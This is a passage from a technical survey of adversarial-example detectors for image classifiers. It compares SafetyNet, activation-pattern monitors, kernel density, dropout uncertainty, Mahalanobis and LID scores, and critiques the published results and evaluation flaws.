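Most of the exact figures for SafetyNet come from SceneProof, an application that checks whether a photograph shows a real scene. The user submits a colour picture with a depth map, an image from a depth sensor that records how far away each point is. A classifier then decides whether the two match. Photographs are easy to edit, but a convincing depth map is much harder to forge, so a forger could instead attack the classifier. In the experiments, the attacker could change only the depth map.

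The real pairs came from Kinect recordings of living rooms and bedrooms. Lu and colleagues made fakes by swapping depth maps between pictures, predicting depth from a single photograph, pasting in rectangular regions, and shifting or rescaling the depth. The training set had 283,560 pairs and the main test set had 115,084. The base classifier was VGG19, with a SafetyNet detector on its fc7 layer.

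The next table covers a random subset of 3,200 test pairs. It gives the share of fake pairs that the classifier labelled "real" and the detector, if one was used, failed to flag. A transfer attack builds its images on a different network and then submits them to this one.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With continuous subnetwork | With SafetyNet on fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
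| Gradient descent on the classifier | 32.8% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| FGSM, transferred from a VGG19 | 30.6% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Gradient descent, transferred from a ResNet | 28.9% | 15.3% | 3.6% |
| FGSM, transferred from a ResNet | 22.2% | 7.6% | 2.8% |

SafetyNet let fewer attacked fakes through than the subnetwork in every row, and it wrongly rejected a similar share of real pairs when there was no attack (9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the subnetwork). With SafetyNet in place, attacking the classifier directly raised a forger's success rate by only 0.2 points, and the transfer attacks succeeded less often than submitting the fake unaltered. SafetyNet also helped against attacks that make real pairs pass as fake. Gradient descent did this 55.3% of the time against the classifier alone and 5.0% of the time with SafetyNet.

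Results on the full test set were less favourable. The fc7 detector flagged 88.6% of attacked fakes and 81.0% of attacked real pairs, but also 11.6% of untouched real pairs and 17.1% of untouched fakes. The subset and full-set results are also hard to reconcile, because the classifier alone mislabelled 16.3% of untouched fakes in the subset and 8.2% in the full set, a gap that random sampling is unlikely to explain.

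Lu and colleagues also tested five kinds of material absent from the training data. The classifier labelled some pairs with a blank depth map "real". Two detectors, on fc6 and fc7, together flagged 82.0% of these, so only 4.2% of all pairs with a blank depth map got through. About 40% of pairs from the Middlebury stereo dataset got through. Their average across the five kinds is 17.3%, but it gives the 30 Middlebury pairs the same weight as 1,449 pairs with a blank depth map. Weighted by the number of pairs, the average is about 7%.

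One of the five kinds was heavily compressed JPEG files, and the fc7 detector flagged 79.2% of them. That is useful in SceneProof, where such pairs count as fakes, but in front of an ordinary classifier the detector would reject most badly compressed photographs. SafetyNet apparently reacts to unfamiliar pictures in general, not only adversarial ones.

### Why attacks might produce odd codes

Lu and colleagues offer a theory of where unfamiliar patterns come from. A ReLU network divides its input space into cells. Within a cell, no ReLU switches on or off, so the network is a linear function. Crossing into another cell switches at least one ReLU. They call a group of cells a "p-domain" if it contains few or no examples, has very low probability under natural pictures, and makes some unit's activation large. An attacker who moves a picture into a p-domain could use that large activation to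 change the label.

They construct such a region explicitly. Let R be the ReLU function. For a single input x, they define a "bar" at position s with half-width ε:

φ(x) = [R(x − s + ε) − 2R(x − s) + R(x − s − ε)] / ε

With s = 0 and ε = 1, the function equals 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 at x = 0, 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5 at x = 0.5, and 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 at x = 2. Its graph is a tent that rises to 1 and is zero outside its width. Adding the tents for n inputs, subtracting n − 1 and applying another ReLU restricts all n inputs at once. With two inputs, this gives 1 at (0, 0), 0.5 at (0.5, 0) and 0 at (0, 2), so only a small patch around the centre is active.

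A network with two ReLU layers can therefore contain a bump of any width at any place. If no training or test picture falls on the bump, it does not affect measured accuracy, so the network could generalise well and still be open to attack.

The construction proves that p-domains are possible. Lu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training produces them, and their arguments are plausible. There are probably so many more cells than training pictures that nearly all the cells are empty. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may be too weak to keep activations small in the empty cells. Training steps that overshoot could leave large values behind, and multiplying weights across many layers could enlarge them. An attack would then have to cross many cell borders to reach a p-domain, which would leave it with an odd pattern.

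Lu and colleagues don't locate a p-domain in a trained network or show that attacked pictures lie in one. Their inference that crossing borders produces odd codes is also weak, because many of the borders belong to units in earlier layers, which SafetyNet doesn't read, and many borders may also separate two ordinary photographs of the same class. DeepFool's success suggests that an attacker can change a label without moving the picture into such an unusual region. Lu and colleagues also use the bump construction to argue that producing a prescribed code is intractable, but that argument concerns informed attackers.

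### What rounding loses and what it may gain

Quantising an activation discards any change that stays within one level. With a single threshold at 1, for example, a unit that rises from 2 to 20 under attack is coded as 1 both before and after. If Yao and colleagues are right that attacks turn features into outliers, the discarded change may be the evidence that matters for detection. Adding thresholds preserves more of these changes, but changes that occur entirely above the highest threshold are still lost.

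Rounding also exaggerates small changes near a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a unit that moves from 0.99 to 1.01 changes its digit. In a layer of thousands of units, some will usually be close to the threshold, so harmless noise can also change the code.

The choice of threshold therefore matters. A unit that is on for 999 of 1,000 clean pictures gives the detector almost no information when it is on. A threshold of zero, the natural choice after a ReLU, works badly after global average pooling. A channel's mean is above zero if even one position in its grid is active, so nearly every channel would count as "on". It is safer to set each unit's threshold at a percentile of its values on clean training pictures.

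In return, the codes are compact, which helps a detector that has to store many examples. A layer of 4,096 activations takes 16 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers and 512 bytes as a binary code. Each unit also counts equally in the distance, whatever its normal range, so the features don't need to be standardised. Quantising may also improve transfer to new attacks, though the evidence for this is the confounded comparison on CIFAR-10. Rounding also makes the detector's gradient zero almost everywhere, which stops a naive attack from following it.

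### Rounding the picture or the network instead

Two other techniques also go by the name of quantisation, and neither produces QFeat.

Some detectors round the input picture. In the toy network, rounding each brightness value of the picture attacked at 8/255 to the nearest tenth restores the clean picture exactly. The network labels the attacked picture "from elsewhere" and the rounded copy "from above", and this disagreement reveals the attack. Feature squeezing, a 2017 method by Xu, Evans and Qi, looks for such disagreements between a picture and its simplified copies. The later detector Hawkeye also compares the classifier's outputs for a picture and a rounded copy. Both methods need at least one extra run of the classifier, whereas SafetyNet runs it once, on the unrounded picture.

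The other technique rounds the activations inside the base classifier, usually to make the network smaller or faster. The next layer computes with the rounded values, so the classifier's predictions can change. SafetyNet rounds only the copy of the activations that goes to the detector, so the classifier still computes with the exact values.

### Later detectors that use binary patterns

Several groups have since built detectors that use binary patterns, but those that tested theirs on adversarial images didn't compare them with SafetyNet. The detectors differ mainly in what each bit represents and in whether they need adversarial images for training.

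A pattern detector can learn from clean pictures alone. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the on/off codes of all correctly classified training pictures, separately for each class. Their monitor warns when a new picture's code differs in more than γ places from every stored code of the predicted class. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a late layer of 40 units:

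| Allowed difference γ | Share of pictures with a warning | Share of those that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |

The network mislabelled 1.19% of the pictures, so the warnings covered about 69% of its errors at γ = 0 but only 16% at γ = 2. A looser match avoids false alarms but misses most errors. The experiment included no adversarial images, so these were all ordinary mistakes. The data structure that stores the codes also becomes impractical above roughly 200 units, so on larger layers the monitor has to use only the units that most influence the class score.

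*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends such monitors to two bits per unit, which gives the same four levels as SafetyNet's quaternary codes. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to convolutional layers in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. They pool each channel, set the threshold at a percentile, and search for the nearest stored pattern, keeping a separate store for each layer and class. They aim to detect images unlike the training data, so this work also leaves open how well stored patterns detect attacks.

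A bit can also record whether a unit *mattered* to the prediction, instead of whether it was on. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, build such a mask, which they name the effective path, as follows:

1. Start from the logit of the predicted class and find the smallest set of inputs that together supply at least half of its value.
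2. Repeat this for each unit in that set, layer by layer, back towards the picture.
3. Merge the masks of all correctly classified training pictures of a class into one class path.
4. For a new picture, compute the share of its path that lies inside the class path, separately for each layer. Do the same for the path that starts from the second-ranked class.
5. Give these shares to a downstream classifier.

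The second-ranked class is useful because it is often the true class of an attacked picture, so its path matches unusually well.

In the toy network, such a mask can change when an on/off code does not. The clean picture and the one attacked at 8/255 both have the code on-on-off. The network classifies the clean picture as "above", whose logit comes entirely from unit 1, and the attacked one as "elsewhere", whose logit comes entirely from unit 2. The mask therefore changes, but this reveals an attack only if the new path is unusual for "elsewhere".

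Qiu and colleagues report that a simple linear model achieves AUCs of 92% to 95% on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, they report 85% to 86% for AlexNet and 88% to 89% for ResNet-50 on most untargeted attacks, but BIM was harder to detect, at 82%. Adding more attacks to the training set made little difference, which suggests that the path shares capture something common to all the attacks. Extracting the full path took 68 seconds per picture on ResNet-50, but extracting only the last few layers took 0.83 seconds.

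Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) were mainly concerned with computational overhead, and in *Ptolemy* they designed hardware for this kind of detector. They reduce the comparison with the class path to a single similarity value and give it to a random forest. The most accurate version reached an average AUC of 94% on AlexNet, but classification took 12.3 times as long. A faster version selects units with a fixed threshold while the network runs, which is closer to SafetyNet's rounding. It added only 2.1% to the running time on AlexNet, but its AUC was 3 points below that of the effective path.

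Overlap between class paths limits these methods, because a picture of one class can more easily pass for another when their paths share more. Gan and colleagues found an average similarity between class paths of 36.2% for AlexNet on ImageNet and 61.2% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Including more units makes the overlap worse. When they required the selected inputs to supply 90% of each unit's value instead of 50%, the AUC fell from 94% to 91%.

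Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, return to plain on/off bits but take them from all 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50, about 6.3 million bits. They look for bits that are usually on for clean pictures and off for attacked ones, or the reverse, and classify pictures by a vote among these bits. No single bit separated the two groups perfectly. Against FGSM with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), five bits gave 83% accuracy on the validation pictures. A larger set reached 89.84% on the test pictures, and a similar detector for DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images, reached 90.81%.

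Those figures are for detectors trained and tested on the same attack. With the larger FGSM set, the detector also rejected 14% of clean validation images, which is too many for most uses. The second ReLU layer supplied more of the useful bits than any other layer, whereas SafetyNet's hypothesis concerns late layers. This may be partly because early layers have about eight times as many units as the last ones. FGSM also changes every pixel by the same amount, and early filters may respond to that texture.

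A detector can also use many thresholds instead of one. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue that an attacker can evade a single threshold by adapting the image to look normal at that value. They sum the channels of the first convolutional layer into one grid, then convert the grid into a binary map at each of many thresholds, set as fractions of the grid's maximum. A clustering algorithm groups the active positions in each map. The detector records the number of active positions, the number of clusters, and the mean and spread of the distances within clusters. A small network then classifies the image from how these four measures change as the threshold rises.

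SpaNN targets adversarial patches, which are visible printed patterns that replace part of a scene. Its detection accuracy was at least 96.64% for image classifiers and 86.13% for object detectors, regardless of the number of patches. A patch produces a dense region of strong activations that clustering can find. An attack that changes every pixel slightly may not produce such a region, so these results don't apply to the small perturbations that SafetyNet was designed to detect.

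## Computing density, distance and dimension scores

SafetyNet gives its RBF-SVM a whole activation code. The density, distance and dimension methods give their classifiers one score per image or per layer, so the classifiers only have to learn a threshold or per-layer weights.

### Kernel density

An attack changes a picture's label without turning it into a natural picture of the new class. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, therefore assume that attacked pictures lie off the data manifold, the thin region of feature space that natural pictures occupy. They test for this with kernel density:

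KD(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the x_i are the n training pictures of the predicted class, and σ is the bandwidth. A low score suggests that x is adversarial. Feinman and colleagues' final formula does not divide by n, which would give higher scores to classes with many training pictures.

The bandwidth sets how far away a training picture can be and still count. Suppose a class has three training pictures. A clean picture lies at distances 1, 2 and 3 from them, and an attacked one at 2, 3 and 4:

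| Bandwidth σ | KD of clean picture | KD of attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.00000004 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At σ = 0.5, almost all of the clean picture's score comes from its nearest neighbour, so the result depends heavily on which pictures are in the training set. At σ = 20, every training picture counts almost equally, so KD ranks pictures with the same predicted class by their Euclidean distance from the class mean.

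Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead chose the bandwidth with the best detection AUC, which requires adversarial images. Their values were 3.79 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, so a bandwidth tuned for one network is a poor guess for another. Many software libraries divide by 2σ² instead of σ², so a bandwidth from this formula has to be divided by √2 before use there.

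The exponent in the KD formula needs a minus sign, which the medical-image study by Ma and colleagues omits. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes KD correctly. At σ = 2, a training picture at distance 4 should add 0.02 to the sum, but without the minus sign it adds 55. A detector built from the printed formula would therefore give the highest density to the most isolated pictures, which should get the lowest.

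KD misses an adversarial image that gets close enough to the wrong class's training images, because its density then looks normal. Feinman and colleagues followed several digits through successive steps of BIM and found that density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one. The two densities usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

### Uncertainty under dropout

To catch some of these cases, Feinman and colleagues add a second score, Bayesian uncertainty. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. The detector leaves dropout on, runs the same picture through the network T = 50 times and measures how much the output probabilities vary:

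U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷ_tᵀŷ_t − ȳᵀȳ

Here ŷ_t is the list of class probabilities in run t, and ȳ is the average of these lists over all runs. If a two-class network gives "above" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in four runs, U is 0.005. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, U is 0.15. Predictions for pictures near a class boundary tend to vary more, because losing a few units can change which class has the highest probability.

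This score fails against an attack that pushes the picture far past the boundary. Feinman and colleagues tested two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10, one that stops as soon as the label flips and one that continues for a fixed number of steps. They also tested JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The next table shows how often each attack moved each score in the expected direction from its value on the original picture. The last column gives the AUC of a logistic regression on both scores.

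| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUC of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.23% |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.05% |
| BIM, continued | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.41% |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.52% |
| CW | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.17% |

The continued version of BIM made the network *more* certain in nearly every case, while density still fell, so the two scores complement each other on that attack. Neither does well on FGSM.

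The reversal can also make a detector fail if it was trained on a different attack. When Ma, Li and colleagues trained an uncertainty detector on FGSM, it learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack. Its AUC on continued BIM was 2.65%, because that attack produces images with low uncertainty. Training on continued BIM instead raised the AUC to 97.32%.

The method also needs a network with dropout. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this as a drastic limit on the method's usefulness, because batch normalisation, another training technique, regularises networks better.

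### Mahalanobis distance

KD gives a shift of a given size the same weight in every direction, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides each shift by how much the features normally vary in that direction. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.1 along another, and the two features are uncorrelated. A shift of 2 along the first gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of (2/2)² = 1, while a shift of only 0.5 along the second gives (0.5/0.1)² = 25.

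Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector. They compute a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how the features vary together around their class means. The score is

M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This score is minus the squared distance to the *nearest* class, so a very negative score is suspicious. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) restates the method with minus the *largest* distance, which would pick the farthest class. That is probably also a misprint, because the paper's preceding step selects the nearest class.

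The justification comes from the final layer. If the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape, then the probability of each class takes exactly the form of a softmax on linear scores. To see why, expand the squared distance:

φᵀΣ⁻¹φ − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes, leaving an expression that is linear in the features. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, which helps measure how far the picture is from all the classes together. Without it, a softmax can be confident about a picture that resembles none of them.

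Gaussian features imply a softmax, but a network with a softmax need not have Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues claim only that it might. Their evidence is that choosing the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the softmax itself. This tests whether the class means are in the right places, but it is weak evidence about the edges of each class's distribution, which a detector depends on.

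The full method has several further steps:

1. Average each channel at the end of every block, and compute the means and covariance for each of these layers.
2. For a new picture, find the nearest class at each layer.
3. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that brings the picture closer to that class, then compute the score again. This is an FGSM step used to make the picture look more normal.
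4. Combine the layers' scores with weights from a logistic regression.

Lee and colleagues measured how much steps 3 and 4 help detect pictures from an unfamiliar dataset, using SVHN pictures and a network trained on CIFAR-10. The plain score had an AUC of 93.92%. Changing the pixels raised it to 98.30%, combining layers to 98.37%, and doing both to 99.14%. The gains may differ on adversarial images.

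Craighero and colleagues cite a conjecture that Lee and colleagues' method works because of the directions in which clean features hardly vary. One of their own results fits this: rescaling the features by their normal variation before giving them to a one-class SVM, a model that learns the outline of clean data, raised its AUC from 82.56% to 90.24% on CW attacks against one CIFAR-10 network. The result covers only one setting, but it separates the effect of rescaling from the rest of the method.

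The score fails when a class doesn't form a single cluster. If pictures of cars from the front and from the side form two clusters, the class mean falls in the gap between them, and an attacked picture in that gap would look like an ideal example of a car.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have equally dense neighbourhoods that differ in shape. Ma, Li and colleagues illustrate this with two points that have the same kernel density (0.92), the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to them, but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

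LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ball by 8. In *m* dimensions the factor is 2^m, so the dimension can be worked out from the growth rate. If F(r) is the chance that a random clean picture lies within distance r of the picture being scored, LID is formally the limit of r × F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero. When F(r) is proportional to r^m, this limit equals m.

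In practice, the detector estimates LID from the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest clean pictures:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k)]

With k = 4, the calculation for two pictures runs as follows:

| Distances | Logarithms of r_i / r_4 | Mean | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.39, −0.69, −0.29, 0 | −0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.16, −0.11, −0.05, 0 | −0.08 | 12.5 |

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so an image's neighbours are almost all at the same distance from it and LID is high. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same 1.7 as distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, although the image is ten times as far from its neighbours.

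#### Why attacked pictures should score higher

Natural pictures vary in relatively few ways, so a clean picture should lie on a low-dimensional surface. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it can push the picture off that surface in many directions. Ma, Li and colleagues expect the attacked picture's neighbours to come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

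Part of this argument is loose. They equate the attacked picture's LID with the dimension of the adversarial region around it, but the neighbours in the estimate are all clean, so it can't measure that region directly. Simple geometry gives a more modest explanation for the higher LID. If a picture has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 and moves 3 units straight off the surface, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5 by Pythagoras. Its LID rises from 1.7 to 4.2 because the distances to the same neighbours are now proportionally more alike.

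#### Batches of 100

Searching the whole training set for neighbours at every layer is slow, so Ma, Li and colleagues use small batches:

1. Take 100 clean pictures. Make an attacked copy of each, and a noisy copy with random changes of the same size.
2. Run all 300 through the network and record the activations of every layer. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26, counting the input and the softmax.
3. At each layer, find each picture's k nearest neighbours among the 100 clean ones and compute its LID.
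4. Train a logistic regression on the resulting list of LID values, with attacked pictures in one group and clean and noisy pictures in the other.

The detector trains on the noisy copies so that it learns not to flag harmless noise. Ma, Li and colleagues tried values of k from 10 upwards and chose 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN.

A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures has about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of even a clean picture must usually include other classes. Those neighbours are hardly local, and the estimate then reflects how the classes are arranged as well as the surface on which the picture lies. Batches of 1,000 improved detection but took more computation.

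The estimate is also noisy. Lorenz and colleagues point out that its variance is the squared dimension divided by the number of neighbours. With k = 20, the standard deviation is about 22% of the dimension, or 0.4 for a dimension of 2 and 11 for a dimension of 50. Halving the error takes four times as many neighbours, and in a batch of 100, 80 neighbours would no longer be local.

#### LID against density and uncertainty

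Ma, Li and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack, using logistic regression throughout. These are their AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | KD | Uncertainty | Both | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.92% | 70.53% | 70.40% | 82.38% |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 68.38% | 81.60% | 81.33% | 82.51% |
| BIM, continued | 98.70% | 97.32% | 98.90% | 99.78% |
| JSMA | 85.77% | 87.36% | 88.91% | 95.87% |
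| CW | 91.35% | 91.39% | 93.77% | 98.94% |

LID also came first for every attack on MNIST and SVHN. The paper describes the margins as large, which is true of FGSM, where LID beat the best alternative by 11 to 14 points. For the two versions of BIM, it led by 0.15 to 3.5 points.

The baselines look fair on CIFAR-10, where the combined scores are within 4 points of Feinman and colleagues' results, but weaker on MNIST. There, Ma, Li and colleagues report 82.43% for the combined detector on FGSM and 90.12% on JSMA, whereas Feinman and colleagues reported 90.57% and 98.13%. Feinman and colleagues' JSMA score is also higher than LID's 92.24%. The networks differed, so this doesn't show that combining KD and uncertainty works better than LID, but it does make LID's lead in every comparison less convincing.

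Some of the attacks also changed the images enough to be fairly easy to detect. The LID paper's code, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), sets the L∞ limit for FGSM and BIM at 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (about 13/255) and 0.13 on SVHN (about 33/255). The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. LID did worse on other networks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, its AUC on CW attacks against CIFAR-10 was 80% to 82%.

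### multiLID: keeping the ratios apart

LID averages the k log-ratios, so very different neighbourhoods can have the same average. Lorenz and colleagues propose multiLID, which instead gives the downstream classifier all k values of −ln(r_i / r_k).

| Distances | multiLID | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.375, 4, 4, 4 | 2.37, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | 0.16, 0.11, 0.05, 0 | 12.5 |

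The first picture has neighbours at steadily increasing distances. The second has one very close neighbour and three distant ones. MultiLID distinguishes these two pictures, but LID does not. The last multiLID value is always zero, so k = 20 gives 19 useful values per layer.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this change separately from their changes to the layers and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with three block outputs and logistic regression in both cases, the AUCs were:

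| Attack | LID | multiLID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.29% | 100% |
| BIM | 77.79% | 98.68% |
| PGD | 73.79% | 100% |
| CW | 81.20% | 100% |

The gains are larger than those from changing the layers. The full method also uses a random forest and more layers, 13 on the CIFAR networks and 17 on the ImageNet one. It scored 100% on all six attacks tested, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With the same layers, ordinary LID scored 56.3% against CW on CIFAR-100.

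Detection went from near guessing to perfect using the same distances, which needs explaining. Averaging may discard a great deal of information, as Lorenz and colleagues argue. But a perfect score on every attack could also mean that the test contained a clue that is missing in real use. Lorenz and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, because they tested each attack separately with fixed settings. The choice of reference pictures is another reason for caution.

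### Is the clean original among the reference pictures?

Step 3 of the LID procedure finds each attacked picture's neighbours in the same batch of 100 clean pictures from which the attacks were made. The batch therefore includes the attacked picture's own clean original, which a deployed detector would never have.

Ma, Li and colleagues write that a new picture should be compared with clean training pictures, which would avoid the problem. But they scored their test pictures by the same steps as the training ones, as Ma's code also does, so the published AUCs come from batches that contain the originals. Craighero and colleagues also take the neighbours from the clean pictures that they attacked.

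The code has a partial safeguard. It sorts the distances and discards the smallest before computing LID. For a clean picture, the smallest is always the distance to itself, which is zero. For an attacked picture, the result depends on where its original lies:

- If the original is its nearest neighbour, the code discards it, and the score is the same as with 99 unrelated pictures. This is likely in early layers, where an attack has barely moved the features.
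- If another clean picture is nearer, the code discards that one instead. The attacked picture loses a genuine neighbour, which a clean picture never does, and its original may stay in the list.

The second case raises the LID of attacked pictures even if their surroundings are not unusual. Suppose a clean picture and an attacked one both have unrelated neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacked picture's original is farther away. With k = 4, the code uses distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the clean picture and gets an LID of 1.7. For the attacked picture, it uses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 2.4.

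The effect is smaller with k = 20, where losing the nearest neighbour raises LID by roughly 16% if neighbours accumulate as the estimator assumes. That is still sizeable next to a random error of 22%, and the detector can add up the effect over several layers. The effect should also be most common in late layers, where the attacked picture has moved towards another class and where Ma, Li and colleagues found LID most useful on CIFAR-10. Some of LID's lead over KD and uncertainty may therefore be an artefact. KD uses training pictures as its reference and uncertainty uses none, so neither benefits in this way.

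The question matters more for multiLID because the classifier sees each ratio separately. Lorenz and colleagues credit Ma's code but describe their reference batch only as clean examples. If the original stayed in the list as a very close neighbour, the first ratio would reveal the attack, as in the second row of the multiLID table. Their FGSM plot is evidence against this, because the nearest-neighbour values are higher for clean pictures. However, discarding a genuine neighbour only for attacked pictures would shift the values in the same direction. It's unclear whether this accounts for much of the difference.

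Rerunning the tests with unrelated reference pictures would settle the question for both scores. Until then, the published LID and multiLID results are weak evidence of how these detectors would perform in use. A builder should take the reference batch from the training set, keep every neighbour, and score clean and attacked pictures against the same batch. Reusing Ma's function unchanged on new pictures discards a genuine neighbour from clean pictures as well as attacked ones, which raises the clean pictures' LID above the level the detector was trained on and may cause false positives.

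### What each score costs

The scores' computing requirements differ mainly in how much clean data the detector must keep. The table assumes CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a layer of 512 features stored as 32-bit numbers.

| Score | What the detector stores | Extra work per picture |
|---|---|---|
| KD | features of all training pictures: 102 MB | distances to 5,000 pictures |
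| Uncertainty | nothing | 50 runs of the network |
| LID or multiLID | one batch of 100: 0.2 MB per layer | 100 distances per layer |
| Mahalanobis | ten means and a covariance matrix: 1.1 MB per layer | ten distances per layer, plus further passes through the network if it changes the pixels |

The storage KD needs grows with the training set. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and 2,048 features, it would need about 10.5 GB, whereas the Mahalanobis means and covariance would take 25 MB. Uncertainty needs little storage but is probably too slow for a busy system. LID's figure assumes pooled features. Ma, Li and colleagues used whole layers, and the first convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network in the code has 32,768 activations, or 13 MB for a batch of 100. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that multiLID could save time by using fewer neighbours, though they recommend 3 in their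 main text and 10 in their appendix.

The Mahalanobis detector's most demanding step is estimating the covariance matrix, which it does in advance. For 512 features the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries. The classes share one matrix because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, too few to compute an invertible matrix this large for each. Pooling over spatial positions is also necessary, because without it a layer with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid would need a matrix of 629 million entries, or 2.5 GB.

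## Choosing and training the downstream classifier

The methods described so far turn an image into one or more numbers, such as a single kernel density, 13 LID scores, 2,048 activations or a binary code thousands of digits long. The downstream classifier uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

### Which classifier suits which input

Logistic regression suits a short list of scores. It multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability. With 13 LID scores it has only 14 numbers to learn, so it needs few training pictures. But increasing a given score can only raise the probability or only lower it, depending on the sign of the weight. Feinman and colleagues' dropout uncertainty, for example, usually rises under FGSM but falls under BIM if BIM continues after the label has flipped. If clean pictures score 0.05, FGSM pictures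 0.15 and BIM pictures 0.001, no weight on this score lets logistic regression flag both attacks and still accept the clean pictures.

A random forest can apply several cut-offs to the same feature. For example, its decision trees can check whether the uncertainty is below 0.01 and whether it is above 0.1. The forest's score is the share of trees that vote "adversarial". Features don't need rescaling, because the trees only compare them with cut-offs. However, a forest can overfit its training pictures, and its scores are coarse. If each of 100 trees casts one vote, there are only 101 possible scores, so there may be no threshold that flags one clean picture in 1,000.

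A neural network suits a long list of activations or a grid with its layout intact, as in the subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues. It can learn combinations of features that no one specified in advance, but it has far more weights to learn. A single layer of 100 units on 2,048 activations has about 205,000 weights, compared with about 2,000 for a linear SVM. The SVM separates the two groups with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest pictures on either side.

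An RBF-SVM suits activation codes, as in SafetyNet, because every unit counts equally in the distance between two codes. Continuous features require standardising each unit first.

These pairings are rules of thumb. Most papers change the features and the classifier together, so their results say little about either choice alone.

### One linear SVM for several kinds of bad input

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, tested how well a single linear detector could identify four kinds of image that a classifier gets wrong: adversarial images, corrupted images (blurred or noisy, for example), images of things outside the training classes, and ordinary mistakes. For CIFAR-10, the detector's input was the 2,048 penultimate activations of a ResNet50 and its ten class probabilities. The probabilities were sorted by size, which removes the identity of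 the top class but preserves its margin over the others.

They trained a linear SVM on equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified images. For comparison, they scored images by the highest class probability alone.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Highest probability alone, AUC | Linear SVM, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Corrupted | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| FGSM | 83.0% | 98.0% |
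| CW (L2) | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| CW (L∞) | 91.6% | 100% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 100% |
| All kinds, one detector | 92.5% | 96.9% |

The activations help most with FGSM and hardly at all with ordinary mistakes. The paper's headline figure for CIFAR-10 is slightly higher, at 97.3%, but the base classifier behind it was trained on extra images of unfamiliar things.

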